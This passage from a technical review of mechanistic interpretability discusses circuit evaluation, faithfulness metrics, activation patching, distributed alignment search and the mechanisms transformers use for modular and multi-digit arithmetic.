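The same study shows how much a circuit's score can depend on which edges the researcher keeps. Suppose a head sends its output to 100 later components, and the search selects three of those edges. Edge-level evaluation keeps the three and ablates the other 97. Source-level evaluation keeps all 100 because the head belongs to the circuit. Many studies use source-level evaluation, although it includes edges that the search did not select.

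For the core in Pythia-1.4B, accuracy was about 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level, a gap of 85 percentage points. The gap in Pythia-70M was 22 points. A source-level test would have made an inadequate set of edges look almost perfect. It would also have hidden the differences between circuits, because two circuits can include different edges from the same components.

These results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that ablating edges instead of heads raised the name circuit's score. The different metrics may explain this. Some edges in the name task lower the right name's logit, so cutting them can increase the logit difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured accuracy on a copying task, where losing connections mostly lowered accuracy. Edge-level evaluation isn't always stricter, but it matches the claim when a researcher says that particular edges make up the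 circuit.

Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task with two known mechanisms to check that their method could detect a real difference. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether a small transformer should copy a token from the prompt or answer from a table memorised in training. Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the later attention heads damaged only copying, and ablating the later MLPs damaged only the memorised answers, so the two rules used different components.

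The search and transfer test gave the right result in all six cases. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and worked equally well on each other's data. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, and transfer efficiency between them was −6%, meaning that edges specific to one rule slightly hurt performance on the other. This makes the result for word frequency much more convincing. However, attention and MLPs are very different mechanisms, so the control doesn't show that the method would detect a subtle difference. The study also scored each edge across all positions together, so it could have missed mechanisms that differ only in the positions where they operate.

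### Models with known circuits

Researchers can count a search method's mistakes if they know which circuit it should find. Suppose a known circuit has 20 edges and a method returns 25, of which 18 are correct. Its recall is 18/20, or 90%, and its precision is 18/25, or 72%. Researchers can make such counts with compiled transformers, whose circuits are known.

Even then, the correct circuit depends on the ablation. One of the two compiled programs computes the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. The transformer has two layers with one head each, and the program uses only the first MLP and the second head. That head reads token positions directly from the input. Positions are the same in the clean and counterfactual inputs, so patching the edge that carries them changes nothing, and the circuit doesn't need that edge. Zero ablation removes the position information, so the circuit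 must then include the edge.

Conmy and colleagues counted this edge as part of the correct circuit but searched with counterfactual activations, which is one reason ACDC appeared to do poorly. When *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* used the same ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, ACDC and two older methods recovered both compiled circuits perfectly.

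Compiled transformers are unrealistically simple because they perform only one task and are unlikely to contain backup components. InterpBench (Gupta and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of semi-synthetic transformers that each implement a specified algorithm but are closer to ordinary trained networks. Mueller and colleagues took the same approach for their benchmark, training a model to contain a known circuit for the name task.

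Results on compiled models may not carry over to trained ones. Both compiled circuits passed all of Shi and colleagues' strict tests, but none of the four circuits from trained models passed them all. Testing a method on a known circuit is useful for finding bugs and checking that the method works in a simple case, but a good score is only weak evidence that it will work on a language model.

### When faithfulness picks the worse circuit

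In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) argue that better search methods won't help if faithfulness scores rank the wrong circuit higher. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits on faithfulness, based on KL divergence from the full model on 100 prompts. They also compared the circuits' behaviour on 100 new prompts, measured in most tasks by the share of answers that matched the full model's. They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness does worse on the new prompts.

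To test the faithfulness score separately from the search methods, they first made circuits by replacing parts of published ones with other components. The published circuits were those for names, greater-than, docstrings and predicting the letters of acronyms. With counterfactual activations, faithfulness misranked between 4% and 8% of the pairs of circuits. With zero ablation, the figure for greater-than rose to 53%, and the preferred circuit did 26 percentage points worse on average. They then compared circuits found by EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a learned mask. With counterfactual activations, faithfulness misranked between 13% and 24% of these pairs, depending on the search method.

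Geng and colleagues attribute these errors to what they call context distortion. Components in a circuit normally take inputs from components outside it, and ablation replaces those inputs. A circuit might therefore score well because it works with the replacement inputs, rather than because it reproduces what the model normally does.

They tested this on 100 misranked pairs by restoring some of the circuits' outside inputs to their normal values, trying up to 50 combinations of inputs for each pair. In 96 cases, at least one combination reversed the ranking, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of inputs was enough, typically those going into a single component.

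The results support the general concern, but the problem is less serious for the usual kind of patching, with counterfactual activations, than the misranking rates alone would imply. In the experiment with edited circuits, the median loss from choosing the wrong circuit under this kind of patching was 1 percentage point, or about three answers out of 300 (each test used 100 prompts with three counterfactuals each). Only 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs involved a loss of 5 points or more. Under zero ablation the median loss was 14 points, which is a much stronger reason to avoid that method.

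Context distortion also affects the standard of comparison, because Geng and colleagues measured behaviour on the new prompts by ablating everything outside the circuit with counterfactual activations. A circuit that gives the same answers as the model in this setting may still reach them differently. The restoration experiment shows that outside inputs can change which circuit looks better. But all 100 pairs were misranked at the start, so it doesn't show how often restoring inputs would reverse a correct ranking.

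### What separate patches leave open

Kadu and colleagues argued in November 2026 that patching one component at a time generally can't test whether a head's effect stays the same when other heads change. Researchers usually measure the effect while the earlier heads are in their clean state, then reuse that number to describe the whole circuit, which assumes that the effect doesn't change.

An idealised case shows how much patching components separately can leave unknown. Suppose the output is a polynomial of degree 3 or less in the values of k components, and each component affects the later ones linearly. Patching the components separately then gives at most 1 + 3k independent constraints. With two components, the polynomial has 10 coefficients and patching gives at most 7 constraints, so at least 30% of the degrees of freedom remain undetermined. With five components, there are 56 coefficients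 and at most 16 constraints, which leaves at least 71% undetermined. The result depends on how the components are connected. For example, if one component affects the other through a softmax, patching can in principle detect every polynomial interaction between the two.

The direct way to check for an interaction is to measure the output in four states. Write Y(A, B) for the output when two components have their clean values, and A′ and B′ for their counterfactual values. The interaction is

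T = Y(A′, B′) − Y(A′, B) − Y(A, B′) + Y(A, B)

T is zero if changing B has the same effect whether or not A has changed. The two rules that separate patches couldn't distinguish were A + B and A + B + (A − 1)(B − 2A), with A = 1 and B = 2 in the clean run and both 0 in the counterfactual run. For A + B, T is 0 − 2 − 1 + 3 = 0. For the longer rule, T is 0 − 0 − 1 + 3 = 2, because changing B lowers the output by 2 when A is clean but has no effect once A has changed.

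Kadu and colleagues used this test to find the small median interaction between the S-inhibition and name mover heads in GPT-2 small. But some interactions were larger, up to 17% of the name mover's effect in a typical run. They repeated the test on 24 new prompts from eight templates, with limits set in advance. In all eight templates, the typical interaction was below 1% of the full range of the name mover's effect.

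The test covers only part of the published mechanism. Kadu and colleagues set the name mover's output directly, so they measured how the two outputs combine afterwards. This design doesn't measure the main role of the S-inhibition heads, which is to change where the name movers attend. The results suggest that adding up these two heads' effects is a good approximation in one small model. They provide little evidence about other circuits, especially those with the AND and OR structures described earlier, where the interaction between components is the mechanism.

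A researcher can't avoid the extra measurements by fitting a curve to the results of separate patches. When Kadu and colleagues tried this with a cubic polynomial, the typical error in predicting the interaction was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.01 when they assumed no interaction.

### Stronger evidence for a circuit

Held-out data guards against circuits that fit only the examples used to find them. Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set for their benchmark, and researchers upload their circuits without seeing it. For the name task, the set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data. Testing on it would catch a circuit that works only for certain names, but not one whose score depends on the choice of ablation.

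The strength of a comparison with random circuits depends on how the random circuits are built. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose random edges that didn't have to connect to one another, so many of those edges could carry no information from the input to the output. Shi and colleagues built their random circuits from complete paths and varied their size, which is a harder test to pass.

Repeating the search separates stable edges from accidental ones. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the edges that most runs had selected, accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points. But their full procedure for the copying task took about 736 hours of GPU time, even though the largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters.

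A test can put a statistical bound on how badly a circuit fails instead of reporting an average. With 59 independently drawn pairs of clean and counterfactual inputs, there is a 95% chance that the largest divergence observed is at least as high as the true 95th percentile. Each pair has a 95% chance of falling below that percentile, so the chance that all 59 do is 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 0.05. Bounding rarer failures takes more data. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that a fairly tight bound on the 99.9th percentile, at 99.9% confidence, needs about 31,000 pairs.

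*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes "anytime-valid" certificates for causal claims about networks. These hold even if the researcher checks the results repeatedly and decides when to stop. A certificate applies only to the inputs and interventions that the researcher sampled from. If the name circuit had a certificate for sentences with eight possible gifts, it would not cover sentences with a ninth.

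## Adapting patching to structured inputs and outputs

Most of the tests above measure how much of a model's behaviour survives an ablation. In a structured task, a researcher can often also predict the exact answer that a patched model should give. A short program can generate any number of input pairs, change one symbol at a time and compute the right answers. Structured tasks also cause difficulties, because many small edits break the formal rules, the position that matters can move between examples, and the output may be a quantity or a long sequence instead of one token.

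### Predicting the result of a swap

Suppose a model adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects that it computes (a + b) + c. This hypothesis is a causal model with one intermediate variable, the partial sum p = a + b. The clean input is 2, 3, 4, with the answer 9, and the counterfactual input is 6, 2, 9, with the answer 17. The partial sum is 5 for the first and 8 for the second. If an activation holds p, patching it from the counterfactual run into the clean run should change the answer to 8 + 4 = 12. Activations that hold something else should give other answers:

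| What the activation holds | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 9 |
| a only | 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 |
| b only | 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 |
| c only | 2 + 3 + 9 = 14 |
| The partial sum, a + b | 8 + 4 = 12 |
| The finished total | 17 |

The logit difference between 9 and 17 would miss most of this, because four of the six predictions are neither number.

One pair of inputs is still not enough to identify the computation. If the model computes a + (b + c), swapping b + c gives 2 + 11 = 13, the same as swapping a. Changing the counterfactual to 6, 2, 10 distinguishes the two swaps, because swapping b + c then gives 14. But no pair can distinguish an activation that holds the partial sum from one that holds a and b side by side, because swapping both numbers always has the same effect as swapping their sum.

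Geiger and colleagues' interchange intervention makes the same swap in the causal model and in the network. The usual score is interchange accuracy, the share of N input pairs on which the two then give the same output:

interchange accuracy = (number of pairs with matching outputs) / N

According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the causal model and the network. In practice, researchers test only a sample of pairs, and which pairs they choose affects the score.

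Mueller and colleagues illustrate the method with the carry in two-digit addition. The clean input is 17 + 25, which carries a 1 from the units, and the counterfactual is 30 + 47, which carries nothing. Swapping only the carry should change the answer from 42 to 32. This is a good pair because neither sum equals 32. Their benchmark also uses pairs such as 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, which have the same tens digits, so that the patch changes little besides the carry. Here the predicted answer is 82, which is also the answer to 11 + 71, so patching the finished total would pass the test too.

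The benchmark combines equal numbers of such pairs and random ones. In half of the random pairs, swapping the carry shouldn't change the answer, so patching an activation that has no effect on the output would still match the causal model. Such an activation would score about 50% on the random pairs and 0% on the others, or 25% overall, so an interchange accuracy of 30% is barely above this baseline. Mueller and colleagues also discard examples that the unpatched model gets wrong, because a causal model of correct addition can't predict that model's mistakes.

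### Variables spread over many neurons

So far, each variable has had its own activation. In a real network, one activation usually holds several variables, and each variable may be spread over many neurons. Suppose two neurons hold u = p + 2c and v = 2p − c, and later layers compute the answer as (3u + v)/5, which equals p + c. The pair (u, v) is (13, 6) in the clean run and (26, 7) in the counterfactual run. Swapping only the first neuron gives an answer of 16.8 and swapping only the second gives 9.2, neither of which matches a prediction in the table.

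The partial sum does have its own direction in this space. When p rises by 1, u rises by 1 and v by 2, so p lies along (1, 2). The researcher can swap only the part of the activation that lies in this direction:

h_new = h + P(h′ − h)

Here h is the clean activation, h′ is the counterfactual one, and P projects a vector onto the chosen subspace. The result is (16, 12), which gives the predicted answer of 12.

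*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which subspace to patch. DAS rotates the activation with a learned matrix, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates the result back. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation so that the patched network gives the causal model's answers as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. The remaining coordinates can hold other variables, or activity that has no effect on behaviour. In the original method, the researcher chooses how many coordinates to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that also learns this number, by giving each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1.

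DAS also helps distinguish a representation of a sum from separate representations of its parts. If the subspace for p holds a and b separately, patching some smaller subspace inside it should change a alone and give 13. The original paper ran this kind of check on two networks with perfect alignments. The first computed whether two things were equal, and its representation of equality did not split into representations of the things compared. The second predicted whether one word entails another, and what looked like a representation of entailment did split into representations of the words' identities. Perfect interchange accuracy for a variable therefore doesn't rule out a simpler representation.

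Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with other methods on several variables, including the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. Suppose the clean question has options labelled A to D, with the fourth correct, and the counterfactual has options labelled P to S, with the second correct. Replacing the clean question's answer position with the counterfactual's should give B, and replacing its answer letter should give Q. The table shows interchange accuracy in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

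| Variable and model | DAS | Selected neurons | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of answer, Gemma-2 2B | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 44 (77) |
| Place of answer, Llama-3.1 8B | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 46 (68) |
| Carry, Gemma-2 2B | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 29 (35) |
| Carry, Llama-3.1 8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 35 (45) |

DAS has an advantage here because it trains directly on the causal model's predictions. It found the place of the answer in both models. For the carry, however, Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as chance and the Llama results as faint signs of success. The models may not compute a carry, or they may store it in a form that no linear subspace captures. The search also covered only two token positions, so its failure to find the carry is weak evidence that the carry is missing.

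### Can a learned subspace mislead?

The main objection to DAS is that it can find a subspace that produces the predicted answers when patched, even though the network never uses it. Suppose another layer also has two neurons. The first always equals p, but later layers don't use it because the partial sum reaches the output by another route. The second is 0 on every ordinary input, but if it changed, later layers would add twice its value to the answer. The activation is (5, 0) in the clean run and (8, 0) in the counterfactual run.

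Swapping along the direction (1, 1) gives (6.5, 1.5). The second neuron then adds 3 to the answer, changing it from 9 to 12 as the causal model predicts for p, even though this layer has no part in the calculation.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls this an interpretability illusion. The illusion requires one direction that correlates with the variable but has no effect on the output, and a dormant direction that can affect the output but normally doesn't vary. The paper argues that a large network is likely to have suitable dormant directions for any given variable. Using a larger subspace doesn't prevent the illusion, since one can always add directions that barely vary. DAS is particularly prone to it because it searches for whatever produces the predicted answer.

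Defenders of DAS can reply that a subspace isn't an illusion just because it contains a direction that has no effect on later layers. In the first example, later layers use only 3u + v, so a change along (1, −3) has no effect on them. The direction (1, 2) is an equal mixture of (1, −3) and (3, 1), the direction they use, but it is still the right direction for p. The two cases differ in whether the network ever produces the patched activation by itself. It produces (16, 12) on the input 6, 2, 4, but it never produces (6.5, 1.5).

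Patching the whole activation is another useful check, since it changes the answer to 17 in the first example and has no effect in the second. The reply seems right to methodologists only if someone runs such checks, because interchange accuracy can be high in both cases.

### Keeping the edited input legal

A letter-counting task shows how formal rules restrict the choice of counterfactuals. *InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on strings such as "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", where the correct output is 8, the number of times v occurs before the bar. Each string contains three different letters, each occurring one to nine times. The model was right on 99.53% of unseen strings.

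The counterfactuals changed one letter before the bar. The new string had to follow the same rules, and its answer had to match the new count. Changing a "v" to "z" is legal, but changing it to "q" would introduce a fourth letter. Even the legal edit changes two variables, because it removes a "v" and adds a "z". Deleting the "v" would avoid this but would shorten the string and shift every later character. Researchers often can't change one variable alone, but they can vary which other variable changes with it. In chess, where the constraints are tighter, researchers have used a weaker model to help pick counterfactual positions.

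With these pairs, Huang and colleagues tested a simple hypothesis about how the model computes its answer. In the first layer, the "v" after the bar would attend to the earlier "v"s and collect their count. In the second layer, the colon would copy the count from that "v" and produce the answer. They patched the relevant head outputs one after another, leaving each patch in place, and measured how much each added to the change in the logit difference. When they patched the output at "v" first, it accounted for the whole effect, and patching the colon afterwards added almost nothing. In the opposite order, the colon's second-layer output accounted for the whole effect. We would expect these results if the count passes along a single chain.

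But the account was incomplete, because the position embeddings also affected the answer when the counterfactual was a random string with a different count. The length of a string is a clue to the count, since a three-letter string must contain one of each letter and a 27-letter string must contain nine of each. The one-letter edits kept the length fixed, so they could not show that the model used this clue. Narrow edits are good for isolating one mechanism, but it helps to check for others with broader edits.

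In the broader pairs, the letter to be counted could differ between the two strings, so patching only the first-layer head output at that position would leave the embedding there representing a different letter. Huang and colleagues avoided this conflict by patching the head output and the embedding together.

### When the relevant position moves

In letter counting, the letters that match the target fall in different positions from string to string. Huang and colleagues object that path patching suits such a task poorly, because the literature usually defines circuits in terms of components and not positions. A circuit of that kind would just connect the embeddings, heads and MLPs of a very small model, so we would learn little from it about how the model counts. The alternative is to find a separate circuit for each string, but this takes many runs, and someone would still have to explain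 what the circuits have in common.

Ignoring positions also distorts the search for circuits. If an edge scores +5 at one position and −5 at another, its total is 0 and the search discards it. An edge that scores 1 at each of ten positions also outranks one that scores 6 at a single position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* measured both effects on the name task in GPT-2 small. Preventing cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.9% when only the data sample changed. Ranking edges by their highest score at any position, instead of their total, changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% when only the data sample changed.

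The paper's method scores each edge separately at each position, including the edges through which a head reads from earlier positions. It replaces one query, key or value vector with the one from the counterfactual input, recomputes the head's output exactly, and uses the gradient to estimate the effect on the metric, as in attribution patching. On the greater-than task, the resulting circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary circuits and were just as faithful. Part of this reduction occurs because an ordinary circuit must keep an edge at every position or at none.

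Greater-than prompts all have the same number of tokens. For inputs of varying length, the paper introduces schemas, which divide each input into named spans. "War" and "Black Plague" can both fill the subject span, although "Black Plague" is longer. The method adds up the scores of all token-level edges between two spans, averages the totals over the examples, and selects a circuit of spans. To test the circuit on an example, it converts each selected edge back into its token-level edges.

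A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote and applied some of the schemas. On the name task, the greater-than task and a test of gender bias, position-aware circuits reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes than ordinary circuits. The automatic schemas worked about as well as human ones when Claude also received information about which tokens most affected the studied model. Without this information, Claude put all four digits of the start year in one span. The human schema separated the first two digits from the last two, the distinction that matters in the greater-than task, and gave more faithful circuits at small sizes.

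Schemas only partly resolve the letter-counting objection. They can mark the bar, the target letter and the colon in strings of different lengths. But a span must be made of consecutive tokens, and the spans must come in the same order in every example. The matching letters are scattered among the others, so a schema would have to put everything before the bar in one span.

In a formal task, a program can label each position by its role, such as "matches the target". Similarly, in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, a variable can correspond to an activation at a position that depends on the input. For multiple choice, one such position is the letter of the right answer, wherever it appears. Labeling positions by role also lets researchers follow a chain of variables through a program whose lines change order.

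### Quantities and moves

If the output is a number, the researcher can use it in place of the logit difference when calculating the normalised effect. For example, if the clean prediction is 2.0 and a patch moves the prediction from 5.0 to 3.5, the patch closes half of the gap, so the normalised effect is 0.5.

A perfect patch need not score 1, however. Suppose the three-number adder outputs its total as a quantity, and the researcher restores the clean partial sum, 5, while the model processes 6, 2, 9. The answer should be 5 + 9 = 14, a recovery of (14 − 17)/(9 − 17) = 0.375. A higher score would mean that the patch had restored more than the partial sum. The formula is undefined when the two totals are equal. The inputs 2, 3, 4 and 6, 2, 1 both add up to 9, so the denominator is 0, yet swapping the second input's partial sum, 8, into the clean run should still change the answer to 8 +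 4 = 12.

It is therefore better to compare the patched output with the causal model's prediction. Mueller and colleagues do this for the name task. Their causal model predicts the logit difference from the position and identity of the repeated name, and their score is the mean squared error of that prediction after a swap. DAS had an error of 2.20 for position and 2.08 for identity, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 for assigning whole heads to each variable. The two signals overlap within heads, but DAS's improvement for position is small.

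When a model chooses among moves, the logit difference may lack a suitable wrong answer, because the best move on the counterfactual board may be illegal on the clean one. Its logit could then be low for reasons unrelated to the choice under study. One solution is to use the log-odds of the right move, ln(p/(1 − p)), which compares it with all other moves together. If a patch lowers the move's probability from 0.8 to 0.5, the log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0. If several moves are equally good, p can be their total probability, as in the greater-than study, which added up the probabilities of all valid years.

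### Answers of several tokens

The simplest way to handle a long answer is to score one step at a time. Suppose a model answers "226 – 68 =" by writing "158" digit by digit, and the counterfactual answer is 185. To study the second digit, the researcher supplies "226 – 68 = 1" and measures the logit of 5 minus the logit of 8. Both answers begin with 1, so the two inputs still differ only in the number being subtracted.

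The third digit is harder to study. If each input keeps its own correct first two digits, 15 or 18, the inputs differ in two places. If both use 15, the counterfactual contains a mistake that the model would not normally make. The first digit that differs is therefore usually the cleanest to study.

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, describes two ways to score a whole answer. The first, next-token patching, supplies the correct earlier tokens at every step and adds up the divergences:

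score = Σ KL(P(tᵢ | prompt, correct earlier tokens) ‖ P*(tᵢ | prompt, correct earlier tokens))

P is the normal model's distribution and P* is the patched model's. Sun used this score for addition problems in Gemma-2-2B, which splits numbers into digits.

The second, joint-token patching, compares the probabilities of complete answers. For two tokens, the score is

KL(P(t₁) ‖ P*(t₁)) + the average of KL(P(t₂ | t₁) ‖ P*(t₂ | t₁)) over first tokens t₁ drawn from P

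This average covers too many possible beginnings to compute exactly when answers are long. But if the normal model gives the right tokens probabilities close to 1, nearly all of the average comes from the correct beginning, and the two scores are almost equal. The score that takes less compute should then be good enough for formal tasks that a model does well. Neither score shows how the patched model would continue from its own mistakes, so a researcher who wants to know what it would write has to have it generate the answer.

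When there is no single right answer, Sun proposes using the model's own response. The clean run contains the response, and the counterfactual run replaces it with padding tokens. Patching from the padded run then finds the components the model needs to reproduce its response. This extends patching to free generation, but it is much less precise than using a good counterfactual because padding removes the whole response at once. Padding may also put the model in an unusual state.

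### Circuits for editing strings

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, studied a task whose outputs are whole sequences. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters, six encoder layers and six decoder layers to carry out ten operations on strings. Six of the operations take one string:

| Operation | Result for A B C D |
|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D |
| Echo | A B C D D |
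| Repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| Reverse | D C B A |
| Swap | D B C A |
| Shift | B C D A |

The other four operations take two strings and either join them, in either order, or remove one. The model solved over 95% of the one-string problems and between 83% and 99% of the two-string problems, depending on the operation.

For each operation, they learned a mask over individual neuron outputs and replaced the rest with averages. The training objective compared the circuit's output with the full model's over the whole sequence. As a check, they compiled four of the operations into small transformers with tracr, and the method recovered every neuron in those circuits. On the trained model, they scored faithfulness from 0 to 1 by how similar the circuit's output distribution was to the full model's. Every one-string circuit scored above 0.94 on its own operation.

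When circuits were tested on other operations, their scores depended heavily on which tokens were counted. The copy circuit scored 0.64 on swap over all output tokens, but only 0.01 on the tokens where the two operations give different results. Swap changes only the first and last tokens, so a circuit that just copies gets everything in between right. Averaging over a long output can therefore hide a circuit's failure on the tokens that distinguish the tasks, so researchers should report the score for those tokens.

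Even the 0.01 has two possible explanations. The copy circuit may lack the neurons needed for swap. The averages that replaced the missing neurons may also have biased the rest of the network towards copying, because they came only from copy problems. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit's behaviour depends on what it leaves out as well as on what it contains.

The echo, repeat and swap circuits all did well at copying, but the copy circuit did badly at their tasks. The copy circuit was also the smallest, and most of it lay inside the others. This fits the idea that the larger circuits reuse a copying mechanism. However, circuits that share many neurons don't necessarily perform the same function. The reverse, swap and shift circuits had some of the highest overlaps, with 36% to 42% of their combined neurons in common, but mostly did poorly on one another's tasks.

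Mondorf and colleagues also joined pairs of circuits by keeping every neuron that belonged to either. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could do the echo task alone, but together they got 78% of the problems right. The swap and reverse circuits together got 33% right on the shift task. Joining circuits could also lower accuracy. The reverse circuit got up to 96% of reversals right alone, but only 45% when combined with the swap circuit. The gains suggest that the model has some reusable parts. However, they could also arise because a joined circuit has more working neurons and fewer replaced by their averages. Ruling out that simpler explanation would require adding the same number of randomly chosen neurons for comparison.

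## Arithmetic

Researchers have studied arithmetic both in small transformers trained only on sums and in language models that learned it from text. Their explanations of the small transformers are much more complete.

### Adding on a clock face

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition. Given two numbers from 0 to 112, the network had to output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon memorised them, but it needed about 10,000 passes through the data to solve the rest. Researchers call this delay grokking.

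The trained network treats each number as an angle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, for example, each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 7 becomes 210°. The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, which are (0, −1) for 9 and (−0.87, −0.5) for 7. It then combines the two using these identities:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The result is (−0.5, 0.87), the cosine and sine of 120°, which represents 4 o'clock. This is correct, since 9 + 7 = 16 and 16 − 12 = 4.

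Each possible answer c then gets a score of cos(30° × (9 + 7 − c)). The right answer, 4, scores 1, but 3 and 5 score almost as high, at 0.87. To separate them, the network repeats the calculation with other angles. If each hour is 150° instead, 4 still scores 1 but 3 and 5 score −0.87. Adding the two scores gives 4 a total of 2, while 3 and 5 get 0 and no wrong answer gets more than 1. The network trained on remainders after division by 113 uses five such angles, or frequencies.

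Nanda and colleagues found this algorithm mainly through Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern down into waves, rather than by patching between inputs. They could record the network's activations for every possible pair of numbers, and these activations consisted of waves at a few frequencies. For 433 of the 512 MLP neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation. Ablations confirmed the account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits clearly increased the loss, the measure of error used in training, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. Patching would probably have helped less, because a one-layer network has few components to choose between and the difficulty was in working out what they calculate.

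*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) compares this "Clock" algorithm with "Pizza", which other small networks use and which simply adds the two vectors. On the 12-hour clock, the sum of (0, −1) and (−0.87, −0.5) points to 240°, halfway between the two angles. The MLP then has to double this angle to 480°, which is 120° again.

A Fourier analysis can also miss a simple algorithm if it takes the numbers in the wrong order. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a one-layer transformer turns multiplication modulo 113 into addition by treating each number as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, or 5. Ordering the numbers by exponent leaves only a few frequencies in the Fourier analysis. Earlier studies of multiplication modulo a prime used the usual order and found every frequency, which suggested a messier method than for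 addition.

### Tracing a sum through a language model

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, used patching to narrow down where GPT-J, a pretrained language model with 6 billion parameters, does arithmetic. They asked it questions such as "How much is 25 plus 7?", then copied the output of one MLP or attention layer at a time into its run on a question with different numbers. The first MLP mattered at the positions of the numbers. At the last position, the attention in layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20 had the largest effects.

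A component at the last position could matter because it carries the numbers or because it carries the result. To distinguish these, Stolfo and colleagues used pairs of questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Swapping a component that holds only the result should change nothing. The MLPs in the second half of the network, at the last position, accounted for 40.2% of the effect of all MLPs when the answers differed, but 4.4% when they were the same. The pattern for attention barely changed. This is good evidence that attention brings the numbers to the last position and the later MLPs produce the result, much as in the greater-than task. The same MLPs accounted for 8.7% when the task for GPT-J was only to find a number in the prompt. Three other models, with 2.8 to 7 billion parameters, showed a similar drop for questions with the same answer.

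Nikankin and colleagues used the same measure of effect in their patching experiments on Llama3-8B, which covered 100 correctly answered prompts for each of the four basic operations and paired each prompt with a random one. For "226 – 68 =" paired with "21 + 17 =", let r be the right answer, 158, and r′ the counterfactual answer, 38. If P is the model's probability before the patch and P* the probability after it,

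effect = ½ × [(P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r)]

Suppose a patch raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4. The two terms are 2 and 1, so the effect is 1.5. Because the changes are relative, very small probabilities can have a large influence. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.0011 makes the first term 10, although the model would still almost never answer 38. This sensitivity doesn't seem to have distorted the results, since using logits instead of probabilities picked out the same components.

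The resulting circuit contains all the MLPs but few attention heads. Of the heads that carry information to the equals sign, three help with every operation, one for each number and one for the operator. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needed 20. Nikankin and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over arithmetic prompts, and faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four operations. This somewhat overstates the circuit's performance, because the score compares the right answer's logit with the highest logit and can be high even when the right answer doesn't rank first. Because the circuit includes every MLP, a high score is also little evidence of how the MLPs compute the answer.

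A finer search found that in the last 16 layers, where the answer emerges, the circuit needed only about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) to remain highly faithful. The important neurons differed between operations. For an average pair of operations, 54% of the neurons that mattered for either one mattered for both.

### A bag of heuristics

To see what these neurons do, Nikankin and colleagues plotted each one's activation against the two numbers in the problem. One neuron in layer 24 is most active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of those answers. Others respond to remainders (such as an even first number), to digit patterns (such as a 5 in the tens place) or to two equal numbers. They call these rules of thumb heuristics and the whole mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

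None of these rules gives the answer alone, but together they can. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the logit of every answer between 150 and 180, a second does the same for answers with a 5 in the tens place, and a third for answers ending in 8. If all three are active for "226 – 68 =", the logit of 158 rises by 3 and no other answer's logit rises by more than 2.

A program matched the neurons to rules. If a rule applied to k prompts, the program found the k prompts that activated the neuron most and checked how many of them fit the rule. For rules about the answer, it also considered how strongly the neuron promoted the right answer on each prompt. If more than 60% fit, the program labeled the neuron with that rule. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation matched at least one rule.

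The threshold is strict for narrow rules but lenient for broad ones. Half of all prompts have an even first number, so a neuron that responded at random would match that rule about 50% of the time. The program also tried a long list of rules on each neuron, which made accidental matches more likely. The 91% is therefore weak evidence by itself, and most of the evidence for heuristics comes from two ablation tests.

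In the first test, the researchers set all the neurons for one rule to zero. On prompts where the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. In the second test, they took one prompt at a time and ablated neurons whose rules applied to it. This did much more damage than ablating the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. The second test gave similar results in Llama3-70B and weaker ones in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

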